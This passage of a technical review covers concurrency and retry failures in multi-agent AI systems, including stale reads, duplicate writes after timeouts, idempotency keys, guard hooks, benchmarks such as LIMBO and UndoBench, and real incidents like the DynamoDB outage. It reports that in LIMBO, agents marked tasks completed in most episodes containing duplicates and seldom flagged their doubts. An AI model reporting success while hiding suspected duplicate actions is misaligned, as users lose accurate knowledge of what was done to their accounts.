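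The last condition failed in 5 of 100 trials, in which the model received the notice but misjudged its relevance. That failure rate may be acceptable for a configuration that somebody can correct later, but a spending limit shouldn't depend on the model's judgment.

Declaring what each tool reads and writes is also a burden, since a shell command doesn't show everything it accesses. CoAgent uses a separate agent to build tools with these declarations. Over 71 AIOpsLab tasks, that agent built 25 tools, and the working agent passed 63 tasks, while an agent with an ordinary shell passed 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the tool list, which served as a checklist of likely faults, so the gain isn't evidence about concurrency.

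### How often agents write from outdated information

Khan also studied outdated reads in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. The central fault in that study is *stale generation*. Agent A reads an item at time *r*, agent B writes a different value to it at time *w*<sub>B</sub>, and A commits its own work at time *w*<sub>A</sub>, with

*r* < *w*<sub>B</sub> < *w*<sub>A</sub>.

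The canary case fits this pattern if the list of services counts as the item.

Khan ran 100 GPT-4o sessions on each of three workloads. Stale generation occurred in 1% of sessions in which a planner handed a plan to an executor, 35% of sessions in which three agents processed a support ticket, and 100% of sessions in which an editor and a reviewer shared a document. The design of the workloads largely determined these rates, because the planner and executor took strict turns, while the editor and reviewer both had to read the document before either wrote. Only the ticket workload depended much on the agents' own timing.

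Outdated information doesn't always affect the result. Khan gave agents the same context twice, first with the old value and then with the new one. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, because its job was to assess the document. The editor wrote its text without relying on what it had read, so its decision didn't change in any of 100 cases. Only about 30% of the faults in that workload therefore changed a decision.

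Khan ran the detector on 600 traces from MAST, a public collection of multi-agent runs, and found no stale generation. If those traces were a random sample, the true rate would very likely be below 0.61%. However, Khan could convert only those 600 of the 1,242 traces, and few of them had agents reading and then overwriting shared state. In another test, based on example projects from popular frameworks, stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 without one.

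Khan's model includes three further faults:

- In a *phantom tool* fault, an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call.
- In *tool-effect reordering*, several effects of one step take place in the wrong order, as Khan also observed in LangGraph.
- In a *causal cascade*, an agent's work survives after the system has withdrawn the work it was based on.

To test the cascade, Khan had an executor carry out a planner's plan and then let a supervisor retract the plan. Supervisors retracted it in 0% to 44.5% of sessions, depending on the model. An unguarded system left the executor's result in place in all 120 of these sessions. A runtime that recorded dependencies between pieces of work removed the result every time.

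### Why the two studies disagree about locks

Lyu and colleagues found that locks removed nearly all the benefit of parallel work. The effect looks milder in Khan's figures, where locks added almost nothing to the cost per session on two of the three workloads. On the third, the ticket workload, they raised it by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Khan also tested snapshot isolation, a form of abort and retry in which each agent works from a fixed view of the data and the runtime rejects its write if that data has since changed. It added little overhead compared with an unguarded system, using about 8% more tokens on the planning workload. It missed stale generation in 3% of ticket sessions because the tested version only checked agents that wrote something. An agent could read the old ticket, write nothing and pass on its conclusion in conversation. A stricter version also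 checks agents that only read.

To evaluate locking, Lyu and colleagues measured the time saved compared with running the agents in turn, whereas Khan's main figures are token counts. Khan points out that an agent waiting for a lock uses time but no tokens.

The locks also worked differently. In the systems that Lyu and colleagues tested, an agent held its locks for the whole task, while Khan's locks covered one cycle of reading, generating and writing. Khan says in one place that a conflicting operation is dropped and in another that it waits and retries. In the editing workload, the runtime discarded the reviewer's change in every session. Dropping an operation adds little overhead, but its work doesn't get done. Lyu and colleagues counted a trial as correct only if its final state matched what the two agents would have produced by working one after the other.

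A later timing test by Khan found no delay distinguishable from normal variation, but this is inconclusive because the test aborted writes at random with a fixed probability instead of making agents compete for a lock.

The studies agree better about the cost of starting again. In Khan's tests under heavy contention, the extra tokens followed a nearly straight line:

extra tokens ≈ 108% × abort rate.

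Each abort added about one repeated generation. At an abort rate of 0.95, the formula gives about 103% more tokens, while Lyu and colleagues measured 83% more at 0.95 aborts per trial. The match is loose because the two studies count aborts differently. Still, it suggests that abort and retry suits agents that rarely collide, since frequent collisions use many more tokens.

### Whether concurrency control should come first

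In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of multi-agent systems should make concurrency control a priority. In their view, many failures that look like poor communication are stale reads and lost updates. In one example, an agent reads utils.py and writes code that calls a function in it, while another agent renames that function. The program breaks even though each agent did its job.

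They argue that some conflict becomes nearly certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is, and that negotiating in natural language uses up tokens. This is their reply to the objection that better models will resolve such conflicts themselves. The canary case partly supports them, since neither agent made an obvious mistake.

Yang and colleagues' estimate of the size of the problem is less convincing. They cite a figure from MAST, in which 36.9% of failures involved misalignment between agents, and attribute these failures to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan's detector found no stale generation in the 600 MAST traces it could process. Both results can be right, because Yang and colleagues also count outdated messages, many of which a detector for shared data would miss. But the 36.9% is not a measured rate of concurrency faults.

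Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share changeable state. Older database research suggests a further limit. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014) found that databases need to coordinate transactions only where an application's rules require it. Of fourteen further benchmark applications, nine had transactions that involved no integrity rules.

Checking rules in the wrong place is an old mistake. *Feral Concurrency Control* (Bailis et al., 2015) examined web applications that enforce rules in their own code instead of in the database. In these applications, two simultaneous requests can both register the same user name.

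### Separate files, separate copies and transactions

The simplest precaution is to give each agent its own files to write. This prevents agents from overwriting each other, but what an agent has read can still go out of date. The agents in the utils.py example wrote to different files, and those in the canary case changed different objects, yet both pairs still produced a bad result.

Developers can also give each agent a separate copy of the project and merge the copies later. Yang and colleagues cite results for CAID, a coding system that does this and checks the merged code. CAID scored 63.3%. A team sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% scored by a single agent.

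A merge tool compares lines of text, so it would accept both the renamed function and the code that still calls it by its old name. A test run after the merge would expose the error. Lyu and colleagues add that nobody can copy and merge a live cluster or a production database this way.

Transactional runtimes leave agents in the shared system but delay some of their effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. It makes local changes in a temporary copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox and checks everything together before release. It can therefore detect when a message to colleagues summarizes a log containing a secret key, even if each step looked harmless. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every forbidden effect before release, while checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. Undoing local changes took a median of 4 milliseconds.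 The tests covered harmful combinations of steps, so they provide little evidence about agents competing for the same data.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, address that competition directly. Atomix numbers the transactions and keeps a marker for each resource, such as a hotel reservation. The marker shows how far all earlier work on that resource has finished. A transaction *T* with number *e*(*T*) may commit only if

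marker(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or may change.

If transactions 5 and 7 involve the same reservation, number 7 waits for number 5. If number 5 changes something that number 7 has read, Atomix aborts number 7 and retries it. Unrelated transactions don't wait for each other.

Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately and cancels them if the transaction fails, so other people may briefly see a booking that later disappears. It holds emails and other irreversible actions until the transaction commits. In tests, it sent all 500 emails it should have sent and none of the 500 it should have withheld. When Mohammadi and colleagues forced several agents to overlap, they found only results that could also have occurred if the agents had run one at a time.

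In another test, 30% of tool calls were made to fail at random. Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks (57%) without leaving stray effects, while most alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. Restoring a saved state and replaying the steps did almost as well, with 16 of 30 (53%), so a simpler method may be enough for this kind of failure.

All these guarantees hold only if every call with an effect goes through Atomix and the developer's description of each tool names every resource the call may touch. Agents wait unnecessarily if the description is too broad and can act on stale data if it is too narrow. The prototype coordinates only agents within a single process.

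## Experiments on retries after uncertain outcomes

Unlike a stale check, which does harm only if something else changes the state, a retry can do harm even when an agent works alone, because a write that timed out may already have taken effect. Several 2026 studies measure how often agents repeat such writes. They use simulated services, so the experimenters can compare the replies an agent saw with what happened.

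### How LIMBO tests an uncertain write

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, by Jiapeng Li, reports the largest of these studies, along with proofs about late commits and idempotency keys. Its test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents do ordinary office tasks, such as announcing a release on two platforms and emailing a summary to the team.

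LIMBO injects one of twelve faults at a chosen write in each job. Some are clear refusals, such as a rate limit. Others produce the hidden outcomes described earlier, such as a lost reply, a late commit, a half-finished batch or a double delivery.

A timeout message is byte-for-byte the same whether or not the write took effect. The agent can check the service's records, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator, who knows whether the write took effect and answers after 15 simulated minutes. Some records are slow to update, and one social platform has no list of posts to check.

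At the end of each episode, a program compares the task with a ledger of everything the services did. An episode counts as an exactly-once success only if every required effect happened, none happened twice and no unrelated record was damaged. An episode with a double charge fails even after a refund, because the service still charged the customer twice.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most used a minimal harness, and the rest used three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

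### When a better model helps

The table shows how often agents in the minimal harness caused a duplicate. It leaves out one older model, GPT-4.1, whose runs were incomplete.

| What happened to the write | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Took effect, but the service returned error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| Took effect 90 seconds after the request | 56% | 70–71% |
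| Reached the service twice | 74% | 75% |

These are rates after an injected fault, so they don't show how often duplicates occur in everyday use.

Frontier models handle a lost reply well because they check the service's records before they retry. This check fails with a late commit, when the original request takes effect only after the model has checked. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. The original request then went through, 90 seconds after it was sent, and the agent reported the task as completed.

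Waiting before retrying didn't help either, because the agents didn't allow for both the late write and the delay before it appeared in the records. In 123 late-commit episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the write, and all 123 produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these involved records that were slow to update. Suppose an email goes out 90 seconds after the request and the Sent folder takes another two minutes to show it. The email becomes visible 210 seconds after the request, but an agent that waits two minutes from the timeout checks too early.

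Agents did much better when they left the write alone. In the 84 late-commit episodes without a repeat, all but 1% were exactly-once successes.

Li fitted a statistical model that predicts duplicates from the language model, the tool contract and the type of fault, then divided the explained variation among these factors. For faults that an immediate look at the records can resolve, the language model accounted for 53% of that variation and the contract for 30%. For late commits and double deliveries, the contract accounted for 81% and the language model for 8%.

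When a write was delivered twice, all eight models in the table had a duplicate rate of 74% or 75%, because an agent that receives a success message has no sign of a problem. The 74% therefore mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes had no protection against repeats.

The rate of duplicates after late commits still depends partly on the model. GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of these cases and Grok 4.7 in 72%. In one episode with the same LinkedIn fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once.

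The 53% and 81% apply to this mix of models and services. In the tests of production harnesses, which used only stronger models, the model's share for the resolvable faults fell to 39%. Li also separated the two kinds of fault after seeing the planned analysis, which pooled them and in which the contract's share was 36% and the model's 9%. The separation makes sense given the proofs, but the analysis needs to be repeated on new data.

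The choice of harness made little difference to the duplicate rate. With the same models, the rate was 27% to 30% for the three production harnesses and 26% for the minimal one. The experiment allowed only LIMBO's tools and gave every harness the same opening instructions, which removed some of the usual differences between harnesses.

The wording of the task had a larger effect. Every instruction ended with a request to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that request, duplicates from resolvable faults rose from 12% to 22%, mostly because of the weaker models. Late-commit duplicates rose from 58% to 71%. Users rarely add such a request, so the main results may understate how often agents duplicate actions in practice.

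Writes that the agent could not look up caused fewer duplicates (13%) than writes it could look up (28% to 31%), which goes against common advice. Frontier agents asked the operator in 87% of cases when they had no records to consult, but they trusted records when these existed, even if they were out of date. The advantage depends on having an operator who always knows the answer, which few companies could provide for every timeout.

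### Automatic retries, waiting and keys

Many software libraries repeat a failed request automatically, as the loop in the example guard does. To test the effect of this, Li added a layer that, without informing the model, repeats requests up to three times if they time out, return a server error or are rate-limited. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. Every time a reply was lost, the layer created a duplicate before the model could check anything.

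A developer who tracks only task completion, token use and speed would probably see the automatic retries as an improvement and keep them. With the retries, the agents still completed the task in 100% of episodes, used about 30% fewer tokens and finished in 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7.

Waiting before checking works if the delay is short and has a known limit. When every late write took effect after exactly 90 seconds, a forced wait of two minutes, plus the time the records needed to update, raised exactly-once success to 99%. With a one-minute wait, it was 43%.

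Li then drew the delays at random from between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Response to a late commit | Exactly-once success | Average time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No added measure | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14.3 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Offer a key on every write | 92% | 0.9 min |

An hour was long enough in only 82% of the cases. The exact figures depend on the chosen range of delays.

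In the standard version of LIMBO, only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. Li made a second version in which every write that is unsafe to repeat accepts one. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

The remaining late-commit duplicates came from inconsistent use of the keys. When agents repeated a write with its original key, none of 432 repeats caused a duplicate. In 56 other repeats, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of these repeats caused duplicates. In two cases the agent changed the key, and both caused duplicates. When a guard attached the keys automatically, exactly-once success across all the faults reached 99%.

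No guard can achieve this without help from the services. Li built an idealized guard that had access to the outcome of every request, including those still in transit. With the standard contracts, it reached only 87%, because it could not stop the network from delivering an unprotected request twice.

LIMBO's services also handle keys perfectly, so the fall from 28% to 4% shows the effect of well-built keys. A real service may delete a key too soon or save an error under it.

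### How a guard's messages change what agents do

A guard affects the model through its messages as well as its refusals. Li tested a guard that looked up the result of an uncertain write before allowing an identical retry, attached keys where services accepted them, and blocked repeats it could not check. The guard also added a note to each uncertain result that it would verify the outcome before any identical retry.

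With this guard, GPT-6 Sol handled late commits worse. It asked the operator in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and it checked and then retried in 88% instead of 59%. The guard's own check could not detect a request still in transit, so it allowed the retries, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

Li concludes that the model chose more cautious responses less often because it had been promised a check. That is plausible, but the drop in requests to the operator accounts for only 9 of the 21 extra percentage points, so the model probably also left uncertain writes alone less often. Removing the note made no difference in a further test, but that test covered only the two models the guard had helped most, not GPT-6 Sol, so nobody has directly tested whether the note caused the change.

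The guard helped a weaker model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, raising its exactly-once success rate across all faults from 59% to 76%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate stayed at 77% because that model already checked before retrying.

The wording of a refusal also affects whether an agent tries again. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a guard blocked writes that had become unsafe, and four small models decided what to do next. The table shows how often they retried the unsafe write.

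| What the guard told the model | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with data from a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The guard would have stopped these attempts too, so the better message mainly prevents wasted calls. The message matters more when an agent can reach the same data by a route the guard doesn't cover.

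The label on a key can mislead a model. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) asked models to make a single decision after a timeout. They explained in the prompt that a retry was safe with the original key and that a different key gave no protection. In some prompts, they also mentioned a second, useless key.

When the prompt called the second key a "candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions. It used the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the second key an "alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. All three models ran on only four tasks, with reasoning switched off, so the result shows that such confusion is possible, but not that it is common. This is another reason to let the harness manage the keys.

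Liu and colleagues also score whether a retry was justified, separately from its outcome. Luna's 11 retries with the wrong key would have caused no duplicate if the original write had never taken effect, so a benchmark that tested only that case would have counted them as successes.

A single decision may not predict what an agent does over a whole task. In a separate RetryBench test without a usable key, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could take many more steps, it caused duplicates in 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

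### Reports of success after a duplicate

In LIMBO, each agent ends with a report, where it can mark the task as completed, partial or failed and list any operations it is unsure about. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also listed no uncertain operations.

Many of these false reports were honest mistakes. After a double delivery, the agent had seen only a success message, and after a late commit, its last check of the records may have shown a single post. But an agent that repeated a write after a timeout had reason to suspect a duplicate, and it usually didn't say so in its final report. A user who reads only that report has no reason to look for a second charge.

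The agents also showed no sign of taking more care with actions they couldn't undo. After an unclear fault, they repeated an email or a comment without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes. The difference may be due to chance.

### Smaller tests of checking before a retry

Mansoor and colleagues used 300 simulated runs to test their wrapper, which sends an idempotency key and checks for the intended effect before retrying. The agent used one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, each call had a 35% chance of timing out after the agent sent it, and smaller chances of other faults.

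At that level, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. Each percentage comes from 25 runs.

The improvement looks large partly because the baseline was artificially weak, with a prompt that instructed the agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out the keys. Most models in LIMBO check without such a wrapper. Li tested a version of the wrapper's check, without the keys, on four models, and exactly-once success changed by no more than three percentage points for any of them. The wrapper is therefore most useful for an agent or program that would otherwise retry blindly.

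A separate experiment on the customer task suggests that the check did most of the work:

| Version | Task success | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, but never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

The version that never retried did at least as well as the full method, perhaps because each retry creates another opportunity for a fault. The difference is small and may be due to chance. In the main experiment, the full method reached 100% success on the same task at the same fault level. Mansoor and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between the experiments to different settings and advise against comparing the two sets of figures.

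A key helps only if the service uses it, as Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *UndoBench*. They ran each of twelve tasks with and without a fault, to separate agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover from the fault. In the main test, the write took effect but the reply was lost. With two small Llama models, blind retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding a key to every call reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the twelve tasks used services that recognized keys.

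The same pattern appeared with two stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. With the original services, the agent recovered in 33% of the trials in which it could do the task without a fault. When Sah and colleagues made all the services recognize keys, recovery rose to 97%, and none of the 960 trials contained a duplicate. These findings support the LIMBO result with different tasks and models.

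Half-finished work was harder to repair. Sah and colleagues interrupted the write partway through in four multi-step tasks. Blind retries and keys never led to a recovery. Checking first led to recovery in 26% of trials. These recoveries all came from one cloud task, where the check showed that the new service was already running, so the agent could move on. In a Git task, a lock file left by the interrupted attempt blocked the next one. In a storage task, the check couldn't detect the half-finished upload. LIMBO's keys did resolve its interrupted batches, but only because its services resumed each batch where it had stopped.

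The main test in UndoBench doesn't penalize too much caution, because the write had always taken effect. A method that never retried would have avoided every duplicate without missing any writes. On seven of the twelve tasks, the method that checks first couldn't look up the result and didn't retry. It got full marks for this, although in practice some of those writes would never have happened.

Sun (2026) avoids this problem by pairing identical timeouts, one where the call had taken effect and one where it had not. According to Li, the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. IdempotencyBench (2026), by Gopnal Swamy, used scripted agents and found that keys protect only if they stay the same across retries. Scripted agents can show how a retry system behaves, but they can't be used to measure how often a live model would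 change a key.

### Retries that overwrite newer data

None of these experiments tests the most damaging retry of a file write, in which the agent resends its old version after a colleague has saved a newer one, and overwrites it. The experiments mostly count duplicates, which an overwrite does not create.

In both LIMBO and UndoBench, each agent works alone, so repeating a write that sets a value can't erase anyone else's work. Blind retries of a change to network routing succeeded in all 80 UndoBench trials. Sah and colleagues class that write as naturally safe to repeat, but it would not be safe if an administrator had changed the routing between attempts.

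Mansoor and colleagues simulate conflicts with another process, but their definition of success covers only the agent's own changes, such as the customer's status or the invoice amount. A run that destroyed the other process's work could therefore still pass. Zheng and colleagues include both timeouts after a commit and changes by a second program, but test them only separately.

The closest example comes from research on replicated databases. Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, used AI agents and the proof language Lean to look for flaws in published methods of keeping several copies of data in agreement. One of the flaws was in the retry procedure of a system called Bodega:

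1. A value starts at 0, and client 1 asks to set it to 1. The write takes effect, but the reply is slow.
2. Client 2 reads the 1 and sets the value to 2.
3. Client 1 gives up waiting and sends its request again under a new identifier.
4. The server treats this as a new write and sets the value back to 1.

Reusing the original identifier would prevent this, as with the key in the notes.md example, but only if the first request had arrived. If it hadn't, client 1's write would take effect after client 2's. The usual standard of correctness for such systems allows that order, so a database can meet the standard and still lose a colleague's edit. Burgelin and colleagues constructed the sequence to show that the flaw exists, so it can't be used to estimate how often such losses occur.

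Some tools already include a defense. *Resilient Write* (2026) describes a file-writing tool for coding agents that can allow a write only if the file's current contents match a hash of what the agent expects to replace.

The hash is optional, though, and without it the tool overwrites whatever it finds. When given a hash, the tool compares it, writes and rereads a temporary copy, and then replaces the file. Unless something else locks the file, another program could save a change between the comparison and the replacement.

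A direct test of the danger would need a second writer who saves the file between the timeout and the retry. The scorer would need to check whether that writer's text survived, as well as whether the agent finished its task.

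## Failures observed in deployed guards, agent tools and automated systems

Stale checks, lost counts and unsafe retries also occur in software in everyday use. Case reports can show that such a failure happened, and often how, but they can't give a failure rate, because people write up the sessions that went wrong and nobody counts the others. The 63 budget overruns and the 17 approval advisories described earlier have the same limitation. Some failures probably go unreported, since a user who loses an edit without an error message may never notice.

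The cases vary widely in quality, from Amazon's detailed account of its own outage to a blog post whose explanation doesn't quite work.

### A hook counter that jumped from 5 to 0

The case closest to the example guard's counter comes from amplihack, an add-on for Claude Code. Amplihack keeps a turn count in a file and updates it from a stop hook, which runs when the model finishes responding. According to rysweet's *Power Steering File Locking*, a technical reference for the add-on, several copies of the hook could run at once, read the same number and write conflicting values. The count went from 5 to 0 instead of 6, which caused endless loops.

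This explanation doesn't account for the drop to zero, because two copies that both read 5 would both write 6, leaving the count only one too low. The drop suggests that one copy failed to read the file and started from a default value, but rysweet doesn't discuss this.

The fix puts a lock around the whole update. If another copy of the hook holds the lock, the hook retries every 50 milliseconds for two seconds, then makes the update without the lock. On Windows, the hook doesn't use a lock and relies on an atomic rename, which doesn't prevent lost counts. rysweet calls the remaining collisions on Windows rare but gives no measurements.

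Going ahead without the lock makes sense for this counter, because a wrong turn count is a smaller nuisance than a hook that freezes the session. A spending cap, however, needs to block the call if it can't get the lock. CLI Agent Spec's *Race Conditions & Concurrency*, a design guide for command-line tools, recommends that a tool in this situation return an error that includes which process holds the lock and how long to wait. The agent can then try again later, and no call goes uncounted.

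The repair may also be incomplete. In the usage example, a program loads the count, adds one and then saves it, and a comment indicates that locking happens at the save. The suggested test runs the same sequence in five parallel threads, each adding one ten times, so the final count should be 50. If the lock covers only the save, the total could be lower. The reference marks testing as complete but gives no results, so a developer who relies on the counter should run the test, preferably many times.

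A count can also be wrong when no calls overlap. In March 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug in which Claude Code stopped tracking cost and tokens whenever it fell back from streaming replies to receiving them whole. A spending limit based on those figures would not have counted those calls.

### Hooks that overlap or run late

Anthropic documents an event that fires after a batch of parallel tool calls finishes, so copies of a counting hook may run at the same time even without helper agents.

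Several hooks can also apply to the same call. As Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* explains, a single "deny" blocks the call whatever the other hooks return. If one hook checks the path and another counts writes, the counting hook may record a write that the path hook blocks, which uses up part of the user's allowance. A developer can avoid this by putting both rules in one hook and counting last, as the example guard does.

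Timeouts are more dangerous for a counter. Claude Code normally lets a call run when its hook times out, so a hook that waits too long for a lock can let a write through uncounted. This can happen even if the developer sets no time limit, because Claude Code then applies a default. To prevent this, the hook needs its own, shorter limit on waiting for the lock, and it must return "deny" when that limit runs out.

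A hook can also signal the harness to continue while the hook finishes its work in the background. The hook can then no longer block or change the call, so Anthropic recommends this only for side effects such as logging. It would be a poor way to update a counter, because several more calls could pass before the hook wrote the new count to the file.

Vendors have also fixed bugs that let a call run even though a guard had rejected it. These are ordinary enforcement bugs that better timing would not have prevented.

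### Settings files that several sessions rewrite

Coding agents often keep their settings in one file that all of a user's sessions share. In *Config file race condition when running multiple CLI sessions simultaneously*, lindz0 reports that each session of GitHub's Copilot CLI read this file at startup, kept the contents in memory and wrote the whole file back after any change. If a user added a trusted folder in one session and then an allowed web address in another, the folder disappeared from the file. This is one user's report about version 0.0.402, but it includes steps to reproduce the problem.

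The lost settings here are permissions. lindz0 describes only lost additions, but the same mechanism could undo a removal. Suppose a user withdraws trust from a folder in one session, and a session that started earlier then saves an unrelated change. The older session would write the folder back into the file, and later sessions would trust it again. A guard that read its rules from this file would allow what the user had just forbidden, even if it applied the rules correctly.

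Each session has to read the file again while holding a lock on it, and change only its own setting. Locking the file only during the save would not help, because the program already has the outdated copy in memory. The CLI Agent Spec guide gives a similar example in which two commands each set one key and the first key is lost. One of the guide's remedies, an atomic rename, would not prevent that loss.

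Overlapping writes can also damage the file itself. ActaVerba's *Kilocode CLI Race Condition* reports that parallel copies of the coding agent Kilo Code left extra closing braces at the end of a settings file, which made it impossible to parse. This could happen if one copy wrote a longer version of the file and another then overwrote the beginning with a shorter version, leaving the end of the longer one in place.

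Claude Code had a similar problem. 4RH1T3CT0R7, in *RFC*, a proposed code change, analyzed a decompiled copy of version 2.1.59. The program already used a lock and an atomic rename for its settings file, but it dropped each protection when that protection failed:

- If the rename failed on Windows, the program overwrote the file in place.
- If it couldn't get the lock, it wrote without one.
- If it read a half-written file, it didn't try again.

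A program that writes without a lock when it can't get one loses its protection when a collision is most likely, because a lock is hardest to get when many processes want it. The hook in amplihack has the same weakness. 4RH1T3CT0R7 counted 74 places in the code that call the save function, so sessions had many chances to collide.

The proposal was to retry instead of dropping the protection, write less often and move frequently changing data to a separate file. A security review then found new risks, including that retries could block the program and that a process could mistake an active lock for an abandoned one and steal it. 4RH1T3CT0R7 revised the plan to address these risks, but the pull request was closed without being merged.

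A copy of the release notes published by paper-clips-net (2026) is good evidence that the fault was real, at least on Windows. It lists a fix in version 2.1.61 for concurrent writes that corrupted the settings file there, but it doesn't confirm every detail of the decompiled analysis. 4RH1T3CT0R7 also links the fault to more than 30 open issues, but several of these may describe the same bug, and many affected users may not have reported it.

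The evidence is weaker for a case involving Git. In *claude code ate my repo*, spikelab describes ten Claude Code sessions that shared one Git index, the file that lists what goes into the next commit. Within four minutes one night, an index containing a single file replaced the full one. A commit made from such an index records every other file as deleted. spikelab suspects that one session briefly removed the index while updating it, and that another found none and created a new one. But Git normally replaces the index with an atomic rename, as spikelab notes, so the index should never be missing. The sessions may well have caused the damage, but probably not in exactly this way.

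### Faults that Khan reproduced in agent frameworks

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan used the project's own regression test to reproduce a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. The fault produced no error message, but an open issue had described it. Khan also expressed the fix in a formal model and used a proof checker to verify that it rules out this kind of lost update.

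Khan found a different fault in LangGraph's ToolNode, which carries out a model's tool calls. ToolNode could apply the effects of several calls in the wrong order. Suppose a model asks to copy draft.md over notes.md and then to replace draft.md with an outline. If the replacement happens first, both files end up containing the outline and the draft text is lost. A guard that checks each call separately will allow both, because only their order is wrong. Khan removed the fault with a sequencer, which makes effects permanent in a fixed order.

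These reproductions show that the faults exist in the published code. Khan points out that finding traces of such inconsistencies in production systems is still an open research problem. The paper's opening example, a flight booked for an outdated date, is invented.

### Restarts that repeated or deleted work

A harness can repeat an entire task by mistake. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates* (2026) reports that when users restored a finished session, or returned to a background session that Claude Code had retired overnight, the chat history could disappear and the first prompt could run again, repeating any side effects.

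If that prompt had been "send the October invoices", customers could have received them twice. The model would have had no record of the first run and so no reason to check whether the invoices had already been sent. A guard would have treated the repeated calls as new requests. Idempotency keys would have helped only if the harness had stored them outside the lost history and could match the new calls to the old ones.

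Before version 2.1.80, another fault could drop the results of parallel tool calls when a session was resumed and show the model a note that the result was missing. An agent that reads this note after a write cannot tell whether the write succeeded, just as if it had timed out, even though the original reply did arrive.

Automatic clean-up can also interfere with a restart. In version 2.1.76, released on March 14, 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code remove worktrees (separate working copies of a Git project) that interrupted parallel runs had left behind. Three days later, the company fixed a race condition in which the clean-up could delete a worktree that an agent had just resumed after a crash. The worktree looked abandoned when the program checked it but was in use again by the time the program deleted it. The release notes record these faults, but not whether anybody lost work to them.

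A tool's own description offers little protection against repeated calls. The idempotent mark in the Model Context Protocol is only a hint, so a guard should rely on it only when it comes from a trusted provider. Even an accurate hint doesn't make it safe to restart a session, because it covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, and a model may generate different arguments when it runs the prompt again.

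### How an old plan took DynamoDB offline

The largest documented case, in Amazon's database service DynamoDB, involved only idempotent updates and no language model. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software that kept those addresses up to date in October 2025. A Planner regularly produced plans listing the servers that should receive traffic. Three independent programs called Enactors applied the plans, so that the work would continue if one failed.

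Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in place. It then worked through a list of endpoints, the names under which customers reach the service. On the night of October 19, this led to the following sequence:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found it newer and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
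3. Another Enactor quickly applied one of these to every endpoint and started deleting very old plans.
4. The slow Enactor reached the main endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but no longer held.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and the endpoint lost all its addresses.

Programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region for nearly three hours. Other Amazon services that depended on DynamoDB had problems until the following afternoon.

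Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained the delay in a talk (machine transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The Enactors used a lock for each endpoint. One Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and waited after each failure, so it fell further behind.

The lock, a DNS record that named the current holder, worked. Each batch of changes began by deleting and recreating that record, and the whole batch failed if the record was no longer what the Enactor expected. This conditional write checked only who held the lock, so when the slow Enactor finally got the lock, it could install an outdated plan.

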